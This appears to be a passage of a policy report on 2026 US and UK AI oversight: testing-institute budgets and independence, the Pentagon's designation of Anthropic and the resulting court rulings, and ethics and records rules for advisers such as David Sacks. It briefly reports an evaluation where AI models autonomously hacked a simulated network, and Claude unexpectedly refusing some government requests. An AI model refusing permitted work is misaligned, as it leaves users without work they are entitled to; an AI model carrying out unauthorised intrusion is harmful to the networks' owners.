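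The hope for money is less well supported. The centre gets $10 million a year from Congress. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brought its 2026 total to about $15 million. The White House can help find sums of that size, but only Congress can provide much more. A House bill taken up in June would raise the centre's funding to $20 million, the most that the appropriations committee's ceiling allowed, and another draft would authorise $100 million.

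The centre could also become irrelevant, in which case nobody would need to censor its work. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, asked what government testing is for if the largest companies are setting up their own evaluation systems and hiring outside firms.

### The British institute

Britain's testers began much closer to the head of government. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak's government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair a new frontier AI taskforce with an initial £100 million. He reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. His advisory board included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the director of GCHQ (Britain's signals intelligence agency) and Paul Christiano, who later joined the American institute.

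The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, the same month the United States created its own institute. The Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four months before Lutnick dropped "safety" from the American institute's name.

| | American centre | British institute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Place in government | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
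| Money | $10 million a year, about $15 million in 2026 with the loan | Roughly $80 million to $90 million a year |
| Staff | Small | More than three times as many |
| Leadership | Acting director who also runs NIST | Interim director from GCHQ, as of July 2026 |
| Power to compel companies | None | None |
| Published findings on American models since June 2026 | None on NIST's news list | Fable 5 in June; two OpenAI models in December |

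The British budget in the table comes from two comparisons, which give roughly the same sum. The Associated Press puts the American centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer adds the loan to the American figure and puts the British budget at almost six times that total.

UK AISI publishes extensively under its own name, including a July comparison of the hacking skills of freely downloadable models. Transformer reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. The Americans may have reported some flaws privately, which could explain part of the gap. But the British team was larger, and that probably made some difference.

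On 1 December 2026 the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The testers had built the network to resist attack and had left no deliberate way in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. Conditions favoured the models, because the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake, which the institute disclosed in the report, gave the models extra access at the start. The institute also said that the result supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating of the models' cyber abilities.

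### Did closeness to power help in Britain?

The prime minister's personal interest helped at the beginning by giving Hogarth money and making it easier to recruit researchers and get chief executives to return calls. In June 2023, Sunak's involvement got OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to promise his government early or priority access to their models. But Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading developers had still not let the institute test models before release.

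After Sunak lost the July 2024 election, the new government kept the British institute's testers and their funding. The American institute was the same age and did much the same work, but it had a harder time after Biden left. By then the British institute was an established part of a ministry with a large budget, so it depended less on support from Downing Street.

Jade Leung, chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, according to Transformer. She can take test results to the prime minister, but the prime minister's staff have no say over the testers' work. The American plan reported in October would give White House officials that say by making them the testers' managers.

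The British arrangement has its own weakness, because testers who also advise on AI policy may start to prefer results that fit their advice, and few outsiders could tell. British ministers are not known to have interfered with a finding, but they have had little reason to. The most important models the institute tests are American, so a bad result does ministers little harm. In Washington the same result could embarrass a company whose chief executive can call the president directly, or give officials grounds to delay a product the president wants on sale. A better test of British independence would be a damaging finding about a system that the British government's own plans depended on.

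### Publication, budget and statute

Statute can't explain the difference between the two countries, at least so far. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in November 2024 that the government would make the British institute an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not direct day to day. A year later the government had not introduced the bill to do this, and the institute had built its reputation without that protection.

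Statutes also protect agencies less than they appear to. Congress created CISA by law, but its staff has still been cut. Putting CAISI into law, as the House bill would, should stop a commerce secretary from abolishing it at will and might make hiring easier. It wouldn't stop the White House from removing a director after four days or asking to see drafts.

Money matters more, because a larger team can test more models and depends less on the companies' help. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Transformer that with $20 million the centre could do "a little bit better, and a little bit more" of what it does now. But a bigger budget would not have got the June assessments published, because the testers already had the results and officials told them to keep quiet.

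Publication probably makes the most difference to independence. If testers routinely publish, a missing report is noticeable, and a minister who blocks one has to explain why. Companies and other researchers can also dispute the findings publicly. The American centre published only by custom, so one instruction from the White House was enough to stop it. A legal duty to report on each major model by a fixed date would be much harder to set aside quietly.

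The need for secrecy is still the best argument against such a duty. Analysts told the Journal that public reports would become unlikely if security agencies took over more of the testing. The Kimi K3 report is a good answer to this argument, since the testers published scores, computing costs and the limits of the test without publishing a working attack. Officials have so far been less open. The cyber director's office refused to hand over important documents about the testing framework, despite an agreement to settle a lawsuit over them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

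OpenAI has worked with the American centre since the Biden years, so the centre may well have tested the Astra models, as British testers did. If it did, officials in Washington have its results, but the American public has to rely on a report from London.

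## Court review of the Pentagon's action against Anthropic

When an agency is sued, it usually has to give the judge the documents behind its decision. That happened in 2026, when Anthropic sued over how the Trump administration had cut it off, months before the June export controls. Two courts reviewed nearly the same events and reached opposite results, but both put on record a good deal about how the officials had decided.

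### The quarrel over two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed history. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

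In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged draft clauses by email from December to early March. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run weapons without a human, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to cover. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, which presumably left Michael little room to grant exceptions.

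Then an Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon software vendor about Claude's role in a military operation. Press reports that Anthropic filed in court identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, but officials began to doubt they could rely on Claude in combat.

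Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but said no supplier would hold a veto. He said he would label the company a supply chain risk unless it accepted all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits, which implied that the company was indispensable rather than a danger.

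Amodei publicly refused on Thursday. At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to apply the label and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic."

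### What the label does in law

A supply-chain designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive computer systems, even as a subcontractor. Hegseth used two laws at once, and the differences between them decided the lawsuits.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | Defence law that Congress passed after a 2010 review of threats to military networks | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
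| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Hegseth's findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security; less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same, plus an urgent need to act at once |
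| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Position in late November 2026 | Struck down | Upheld, with a request for rehearing pending |

Section 3252 doesn't let a defence secretary bar a company from the rest of the government or stop contractors from dealing with it on unrelated work. Government lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for his boycott, but he never withdrew it.

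### Who decided, and on what advice

Trump and Hegseth announced the decision, and Michael gave the reasons afterwards. None of them has a technical background. Hegseth came from the National Guard and television, and Michael came from the business side of Uber. Lin's order doesn't identify who advised Trump before he posted. It seems unlikely that a lawyer cleared Hegseth's post, since his own lawyers couldn't defend its most sweeping sentence.

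Michael's four-page memorandum is dated Monday 2 March, one business day after the posts. Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day, on the recommendation of his acquisition chief and his chief information officer, who attached the memo. The file also contains a vendor's background report on Anthropic, in which Lin found no evidence of the supposed risks. The Pentagon's regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but there wasn't one. Michael said a reorganisation had passed this work to his office because of its expertise, although nobody had amended the regulation. He was also negotiating with Amodei, so he was assessing the risk from a company he had spent three months arguing with.

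Michael's main technical claim was wrong. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic's executives explained in sworn statements that it can't do either. Once a model is running on Pentagon systems it doesn't change, and the company can't access it, switch it off or see what users type. A new version is a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government didn't dispute any of this. Michael repeated his warning in a court declaration on 17 March, but a second declaration a week later left it out and discussed only the risk that a future version might contain hidden flaws.

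This is probably the best-documented technical error by senior officials in any AI security decision of 2026, because the government's lawyers abandoned the claim. Michael could have checked it with engineers in the Pentagon's research and engineering office, which he runs, or with Amodei, whom he was already emailing. Lin thought Anthropic could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding if anyone had shown it the reasoning. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it received the determination, dated 3 March, only on 19 March, ten days after it had sued. Still, a correction probably would not have changed much by then, since Hegseth had already told the public that his decision was final.

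The filings also include an email that Michael sent to Amodei on 4 March, two days after he had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. He wrote, "I think we are very close here," and seems to have attached new contract language. The email is hard to reconcile with the government's statement to Lin that it feared tampering whatever the contract said, because a deal would not have removed that danger. It would be easier to defend if the danger lay in Anthropic's terms, since better terms would have removed it.

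### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's argument begins with Michael's complaint on CNBC about suppliers who insert their own policy preferences into an operation. Congress and the courts already limit what the military may do, and a supplier that adds further limits takes some decisions away from commanders. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception. No officer would want to do that during an attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any say beyond its two restrictions, but having to request such an exception, even rarely, would be a real problem in wartime.

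The rest of the argument is about trust. Nobody can inspect a large AI model and list the requests it will refuse, so a buyer depends on the maker's good faith. Government lawyers cited Claude's refusal of some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem, but the episode showed that a government user could meet an unexpected refusal.

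Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which is sympathetic to the administration, accepts that courts may review such decisions. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses. The list of briefs in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) includes fifteen outside briefs for Anthropic and only one, Thayer's, for the government. Anthropic's supporters included former military leaders, 149 former judges and Dean Ball, who had drafted much of the administration's own AI strategy.

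All this is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company. Lin agreed that it could, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. The government had a stronger argument about subcontractors, because ending Anthropic's own contract wouldn't remove Claude from other companies' products that the military used. Lin replied that ordinary procurement rules seem to cover risky subcontractors too, and that Michael hadn't raised the point in his memo. But none of the Pentagon's reasons explains why the federal housing regulator had to stop using Claude.

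### The rulings

In the California case, Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that stopped the agencies from carrying out Trump's and Hegseth's orders while the lawsuit continued. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by ordinary means. The government appealed but didn't ask for an emergency stay.

On 8 April, a panel of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the Pentagon's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. From then on, Anthropic was excluded from Pentagon work, but other agencies could use its models. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports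 that the Pentagon reconsidered the designation and reaffirmed it on 3 June.

**27 August, California.** Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims:

- The government had punished the company for its public criticism, which violates the First Amendment. Michael's memo itself gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown.
- It had given Anthropic no notice and no chance to reply beforehand, which the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process required.
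- Openly insisting on contract terms isn't sabotage or subversion, so § 3252 didn't apply.
- Hegseth had skipped required steps. He sent six congressional committees identical letters with none of the required discussion of milder measures.
- The stated reasons looked like a pretext for a decision already made.

The judge cancelled the designation and permanently barred agencies from enforcing the orders. Anthropic lost its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and some of its claims against agencies that had taken no final action.

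On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Neomi Rao, held that a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks "manipulates" it. The majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions," but wrote that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the opinion. Katsas did not dispute Lin's reading of § 3252, because "adversary" and "subvert" imply hostility, while the words of § 4713 need not.

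The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with a model already in use. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the majority thought it enough that the company trains the model and could in theory supply an altered update. The majority also accepted that Hegseth could prefer a "clean break" to reviewing Claude's uses system by system, and that a hearing after the fact was sufficient.

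Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list of hostile acts and should mean something similarly deceptive. She warned that the majority's reading would let officials label any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions they dislike. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, written by contracting lawyers, gives the example of a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying. Party doesn't explain the split well, since Republican presidents nominated all three judges. Trump chose Katsas and Rao, and George H. W. Bush chose Henderson.

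The two courts disagreed most sharply about retaliation. Katsas noted that Anthropic had campaigned on AI safety for years without trouble, and that the Pentagon kept bargaining after the company published its views. He concluded that the contract dispute had caused the exclusion. Lin took the continued bargaining as a sign that the public punishment had a separate purpose. Her reading fits the government-wide ban and the boycott much better, because a dispute over one department's contract can't account for either. Katsas had to explain only the narrower exclusion from Pentagon work, and Anthropic's refusal of a standard Pentagon clause explains most of that. The memo's complaints about the press still weaken his conclusion.

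### Why judges defer on national security

Judges usually defer to officials on national security for two reasons that are easy to confuse. Officials know more, because they see intelligence and spend their careers predicting threats. They are also responsible for these decisions, which the Constitution and Congress assign to the president and cabinet secretaries, who are accountable if soldiers die.

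The government told Lin that predicting supply-chain risk fell within its "special expertise." That argument was hard to sustain when the intelligence office had written nothing and Michael's main technical claim had collapsed. *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* (Tuli, 2026), an essay on this case, argues that courts need to tell genuine security judgments from pretextual ones. Lin looked at timing to do this. In a 2022 immigration case, officials had made their preference known in advance, but the Supreme Court accepted the agency's reasons because the agency then spent six weeks reconsidering. Michael produced his reasons in one business day.

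The majority in Washington relied more on responsibility, holding that it was Hegseth's job to balance the risks of a new technology. That reason holds even if the memo was bad. A defence secretary may decide without consulting engineers, and a judge who wrongly overrules him in wartime could do more harm than one who wrongly leaves a company without contracts. But overruling Hegseth risked less harm than this suggests, because neither lawsuit required the Pentagon to buy Claude. The government also couldn't show Lin any harm from five months under her injunction, although the second designation protected the Pentagon's position throughout.

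Urgency is the weakest part of the majority's reasoning. The majority held that Anthropic, an American company, could wait for its hearing until after the Pentagon had acted because the department needed to move fast, but the Pentagon had given itself 180 days to remove Claude. Five weeks earlier, on 18 August, the same appeals court had ruled that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a Chinese technology company, notice and a chance to respond before listing it as a Chinese military company. The listing stayed in place while the Pentagon corrected the error.

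On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former security officials filed a supporting brief, arguing that "conclusion first and justification later is the hallmark of pretext" (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The administration replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of wide importance, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that may cover ordinary software vendors. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The court had not decided whether to rehear the case when he wrote on 20 November.

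The courts blocked the broadest orders in 27 days but had not settled the dispute over the Pentagon's own ban after almost nine months. Even those 27 days harmed Anthropic. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. Anthropic could afford to sue in two courts at once within ten days of the posts, but a small supplier that depended on Pentagon contracts would probably have signed.

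## Ethics rules, records laws and Congress

Courts can review only decisions that somebody challenges, and nobody was in a position to sue over David Sacks's call to Trump in May 2026. The United States relies on ethics rules, records laws, appointment rules and questions from Congress to oversee contacts like that one. Most of the ethics and records rules that apply to a person depend on their job. Sacks is a useful test case because he has advised the same president on the same subject from different positions.

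### Sacks as czar

From January 2025 Sacks was a special government employee, a temporary appointee who may work no more than 130 days in any 365. Unlike ordinary federal employees, special government employees may take outside pay for doing their government jobs, and Sacks stayed on as a partner at Craft Ventures, his venture capital firm. According to press reports cited in a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren (Senate Banking Committee (2025)), the job was scaled back before he took it. He reportedly didn't want to sell his stake in Craft or take a full-time post that needed Senate confirmation. If so, he had some say in which rules would apply to him.

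Sacks said he wanted to spend half his time in Washington. Half of a normal working year is 130 days, which would just fit the limit if he did almost no government work in California, because the Office of Government Ethics counts any day on which a temporary employee does more than trivial tasks. In September 2025, Warren and seven other members of Congress calculated that he would have passed the limit on 25 July if he had worked every weekday, and they asked him for a list of the days he had worked (Office of Senator Warren, 2025). The White House said it counted only the days when he did the czar's work, but the total was not public, so outsiders could not check it.

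The stronger rule is section 208 of the federal criminal code. It bars officials, including temporary ones, from working on a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of a firm where they are a partner. The president and vice president are exempt. In a typical agreement, posted on the Office of Government Ethics website, an incoming US chief technology officer promises to stay out of such matters unless he first gets a written waiver or qualifies for an exemption.

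The White House gave Sacks ethics waivers. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* quotes the crypto waiver, dated 5 March 2025, as covering "particular matters of general applicability." In ethics law that means rules for a whole industry, so the waiver would not cover a decision about one named company. Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million of crypto assets, at least $85 million of it his own. The White House reasoned that his remaining crypto holdings were under 3.8 per cent of his investments, too small a share to affect his integrity. A percentage is an odd measure for a very rich man, since 3.8 per cent of $1 billion is $38 million. Warren also pointed out that his disclosure form wasn't public, so outsiders couldn't check the figure.

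Axios (2025) reported that a White House memo posted online on 13 June 2025 showed David Sacks selling holdings in companies such as xAI and Meta. He had been advising on AI for almost five months by then. *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), an NPR story published by Michigan Public, reports that he and his venture capital firm, Craft, still held more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI.

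Kathleen Clark, who teaches government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the waivers a "sham" and compared them to a presidential pardon in advance. Sacks replied that selling had cost him a lot of money and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers. "Approved" may be too strong, because by Warren's account the crypto waiver records only that the White House consulted the office, and emphasises that the decision belonged to the White House. Trump had fired the office's director a month before the crypto waiver. By May its acting head was Jamieson Greer, who was hardly independent because he was also Trump's trade representative.

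Clark went further than the evidence in saying that the waivers were meant to let Sacks profit. *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), a New York Times investigation, found that he had helped to shape policies that aid many of his own investments. That finding concerns the policies' effects, and he might have favoured the same policies without those investments. He sold his holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI, which develop large models, so rules on frontier models would affect them most directly. Sacks helped to write the December 2025 order against state AI laws, and the start-ups that Craft still holds had more to gain from it. The investor Marc Andreessen was calling a patchwork of state laws "a startup killer" at the time.

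### Sacks as co-chair

Trump appointed the first members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology on 25 March 2026, according to the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026). A day later, David Sacks said his time as a special government employee had run out, according to *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. But a senior adviser told Fox Business that Sacks would "always be [Trump's] crypto and AI czar" (*Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*).

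The difference matters legally because, if Sacks had used up his days and kept doing the czar's work, the lighter rules should have stopped applying to him, including the one that let Craft pay him. Later descriptions mostly support the Reuters version. MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026) identified him as the council's co-chair on 2 June, and Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile from a campaign group, called him the "former" czar in July. But in September, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* described him as a top Trump adviser on AI.

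The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers bodies like the council. An advisory committee must have a charter and a balanced membership, announce its meetings, normally hold them in public, keep minutes, and let people see its papers. Congress wanted to stop groups of outsiders from advising the government in private. But a member acting alone isn't a committee, so none of these duties applied when Sacks phoned Trump in May.

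Zuckerberg and Huang also sit on the council, and both privately told Trump their objections to Hassabis's standards body. If Trump had asked the council for its opinion instead, members would have had to give it at a meeting with notice and minutes, and Hassabis could have read the objections and answered them.

The Act is also easy to avoid. It does not apply to a group made up entirely of federal employees, so it presumably does not cover the Super Intelligence Force. Executives can attend such a group's meetings without bringing it under the Act, because the D.C. Circuit ruled in 2005, in a case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, that outsiders count as members only if they have a vote or a veto.

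Section 208 may still have applied to Sacks as co-chair. Committee members often serve as special government employees, but they can get a waiver more easily, because the appointing official need only certify that the committee's need for the person outweighs the conflict. It is less clear whether a personal call to the president counts as government work. A lawyer for Sacks would say he called as a friend of the president, while a prosecutor could argue that he was a federal adviser discussing a federal order in his own field.

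| | As czar, from January 2025 to March 2026 | As co-chair, from March 2026 | As a private caller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limit on days | 130 in any 365 | The same, if he is a special government employee | None |
| Conflict-of-interest law | Applied, subject to his waivers | Applies if he is a special government employee, with an easier waiver | Does not apply |
| Open meetings and minutes | Not required | Required for the council, but not for his own calls | Not required |
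| Written records | Presidential Records Act | Council papers open to the public, with exceptions | Whatever White House staff write down |
| Senate confirmation | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The rules were therefore strictest in his first job. If he gave up the second, almost none of them would apply, and he could keep phoning Trump as a private citizen with no duty to disclose what he owns.

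### Presidential records

Until the 1970s, presidents owned their papers. Congress changed that after Richard Nixon made a deal that would have allowed him to have the Oval Office tapes destroyed. *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that under the law that followed, the Presidential Records Act of 1978, the public owns the records that a president and his staff create in their official work. The president must also make sure that his decisions are "adequately documented."

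While the president is in office, he controls who sees his records, and Congress has no right of access. The public must wait at least five years after he leaves, and he can restrict some categories, including confidential advice, for up to twelve. If Trump's term ends in January 2029, the public could request notes of a 2026 conversation about AI in 2034 at the earliest, and perhaps not before 2041. The Act is useful to historians and later administrations, but the records become available too late to help a company or a senator disputing a decision now.

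On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion that the whole Act is unconstitutional and that Trump need not obey it. The Freedom of the Press Foundation (2026) alleges in a lawsuit that the White House had asked for that conclusion. The White House then relaxed its rules on keeping text messages and encouraged staff to summarise important exchanges in emails or memos, according to The Daily Record (2026). Under the guidance quoted by Above the Law, staff didn't need to keep messages such as "call me," which can be the only evidence of who contacted whom, and when.

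On 20 May, the day Sacks began raising objections to the AI order, Judge John Bates, a George W. Bush appointee, ordered White House staff to obey the Presidential Records Act. The injunction took effect on 26 May, so staff were still working under the relaxed rules when Sacks phoned Trump on 21 May. It also bars staff from using texts or disappearing messages for official business unless they copy them to an official account, according to American Oversight, a watchdog group that brought the case. It covers Susie Wiles, Stephen Miller and the National Security Council, but not Trump or JD Vance, CBS News reported. Bates noted that courts generally can't give the president orders about his official duties. Staff must keep any note Trump sends them about a call, but a call he tells nobody about may leave no record.

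The legal argument against the Act looks weak. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Supreme Court upheld a similar law about Nixon's own papers in 1977, and that the opinion ignores Congress's constitutional power over government property. A letter from the Senate Homeland Security Committee (2026) rejects the opinion for largely the same reasons. According to KJZZ's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026), Michael Edney, a lawyer who worked for George W. Bush, defends the administration's position as a correction of post-Watergate overreach but thinks Congress could probably pass a "thoughtful" law on preserving records. The administration says record-keeping is a burden and may stop advisers from speaking honestly. The concern about honesty has some merit, since people write less when they expect others to read it, but the long delay before release already protects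 advisers from most of this effect. Three appeals judges heard the case on 16 October and pressed the government's lawyer hard on where the president's authority over his papers would end (Foretek, 2026).

John Bellinger, the National Security Council's legal adviser under Bush, told NPR that he and his colleagues sometimes asked for Bill Clinton's papers to learn what Clinton and foreign leaders had said to each other. Presidents now bargain with companies too, and a successor who wanted to change the terms of Nvidia's chip sales to China would want to know what Trump had promised Huang.

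### Freedom of information and the contacts nobody records

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request documents from a federal agency and sue if it refuses. It covers Treasury, Commerce and the White House's science office. It has not covered the president's closest staff since a 1980 Supreme Court decision, and courts have since excluded the National Security Council too. Whether the Act covers notes of a call therefore depends on which official took the call. If Bessent's staff took notes when Andy Jassy told him about Fable, those notes are Treasury records and a reporter can request them, though Treasury could withhold classified passages, trade secrets and internal advice. Notes of Sacks's call to Trump would be presidential records, which stay closed to the public for years.

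Some contacts may leave no official record at all, because no rule obliges anyone to make one:

- **Calls to the president's own phone.** The duty to document covers decisions, and a president can document a decision without mentioning who talked him into it.
- **Calls from chief executives to officials.** Lobbying law requires a person to register only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their work for a client, which is rarely true of a chief executive. Companies file quarterly reports on their lobbyists, but these list subjects and agencies, not what anyone said.
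- **Conversations at dinners and clubs.** The White House AI accord grew out of one between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson. Congress isn't covered by the Freedom of Information Act either.
- **Visits.** Biden published White House visitor logs by choice. A federal appeals court ruled in 2013 that the public can't use the Freedom of Information Act to get the logs of visits to the president's own offices.

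In October, two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to Trump about reports that he had "spent hours" in December 2025 talking to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company, during an Oval Office meeting with Musk. He reportedly asked it how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of Nicolás Maduro. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that Raskin and Garcia think both his questions and its answers are presidential records. They're probably right if he was doing official work, but the law relies on staff to file papers, so a conversation on someone else's app can easily go unfiled.

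### Confirmation and acting officials

Officials who go through Senate confirmation have a public hearing and a published ethics agreement, and they expect to testify again. Department heads, the national cyber director and the director of national intelligence need confirmation, but White House aides don't. Of the eleven people who appear most often in accounts of AI security decisions, Sacks, Sriram Krishnan, Wiles and Miller held jobs that didn't require it. Clayton's work as AI czar and head of the Super Intelligence Force doesn't require it either. A hearing doesn't guarantee expertise, as Cairncross's confirmation showed.

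The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 limits who can temporarily fill a Senate-confirmed post. The president may choose the office's first deputy, someone the Senate has confirmed for another post, or a senior employee of the same agency. Clayton qualifies because the Senate confirmed him as director of national intelligence. A nominee for the permanent job generally can't fill it temporarily unless they were the first deputy for at least 90 days in the year before the vacancy.

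This explains why Clayton replaced Kirsten Davies as the choice for acting director in November. A White House official quoted in MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* said Davies couldn't serve as acting director once Trump had decided to nominate her for the permanent job. The bar begins only when the president sends the nomination to the Senate, and the official gave no date for that. Davies could perhaps have served for a few weeks, but Trump would then have needed another acting director.

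An acting director can normally serve for 210 days after the vacancy, in this case until about mid-June 2027, and longer while a nomination is before the Senate. A slow confirmation would therefore leave Clayton in the job, and the White House decides when to submit a nomination.

The Act applies when an official "dies, resigns, or is otherwise unable" to do the job, and lawyers disagree about whether that includes being fired. Accounts of Cairncross's departure differ, but Yeni Şafak's *Trump names Jay Clayton acting national cyber director*, citing the Washington Post, says Trump fired him. If so, somebody could argue that Clayton's appointment is invalid. That argument would probably achieve little, because the Act cancels only actions that a law reserves to the office itself, and the national cyber director mostly coordinates other people's work.

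Joe Biden also left this post to an acting director for months. Kemba Walden, who had wide support among cybersecurity specialists, served after Chris Inglis left in early 2023. The White House decided not to nominate her, reportedly because it feared her personal debts would complicate confirmation, according to IT Brew's *Kemba Walden won’t get permanent national cyber director role* (2023). The law treats Walden, a specialist who was already working in the office, the same as Clayton, a lawyer with two other jobs.

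### Outside-funded staff under Biden

Republicans have made a related complaint about the Biden White House, where the outside money came from a university and, indirectly, a foundation. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Jason Matheny, a senior technology adviser to Biden in 2021 and 2022, brought in Ben Buchanan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and nonprofits. Both came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Matheny had founded.

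Georgetown kept paying Buchanan, and the government reimbursed it monthly. The centre got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. The foundation's main donors were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021. Buchanan later helped design the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep chip controls.

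Republican senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies in 2024 that such "AI fellows" might be shaping policy for their organisations' funders. He said large AI companies were influencing Biden's policy "from the inside." Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff." He added that Congress passed the law to bring in academics with technical knowledge, and that Trump has used it too.

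The standard applied to Sacks covers who paid the person, what they stood to gain, and what outsiders could see. Buchanan compares better on pay, because taxpayers covered his salary in the end. He compares much better on personal gain, since nobody has shown that he owned anything the chip rules would make more valuable, while Sacks and his firm kept hundreds of holdings. Moskovitz's investment is only distantly connected to Buchanan's advice, and the timing weakens Cruz's case. Buchanan's chip restrictions began in 2022, before Anthropic sold a product, and the company's letter to Trump came after Buchanan had left. The Examiner itself notes that donors often fund people who already agree with them.

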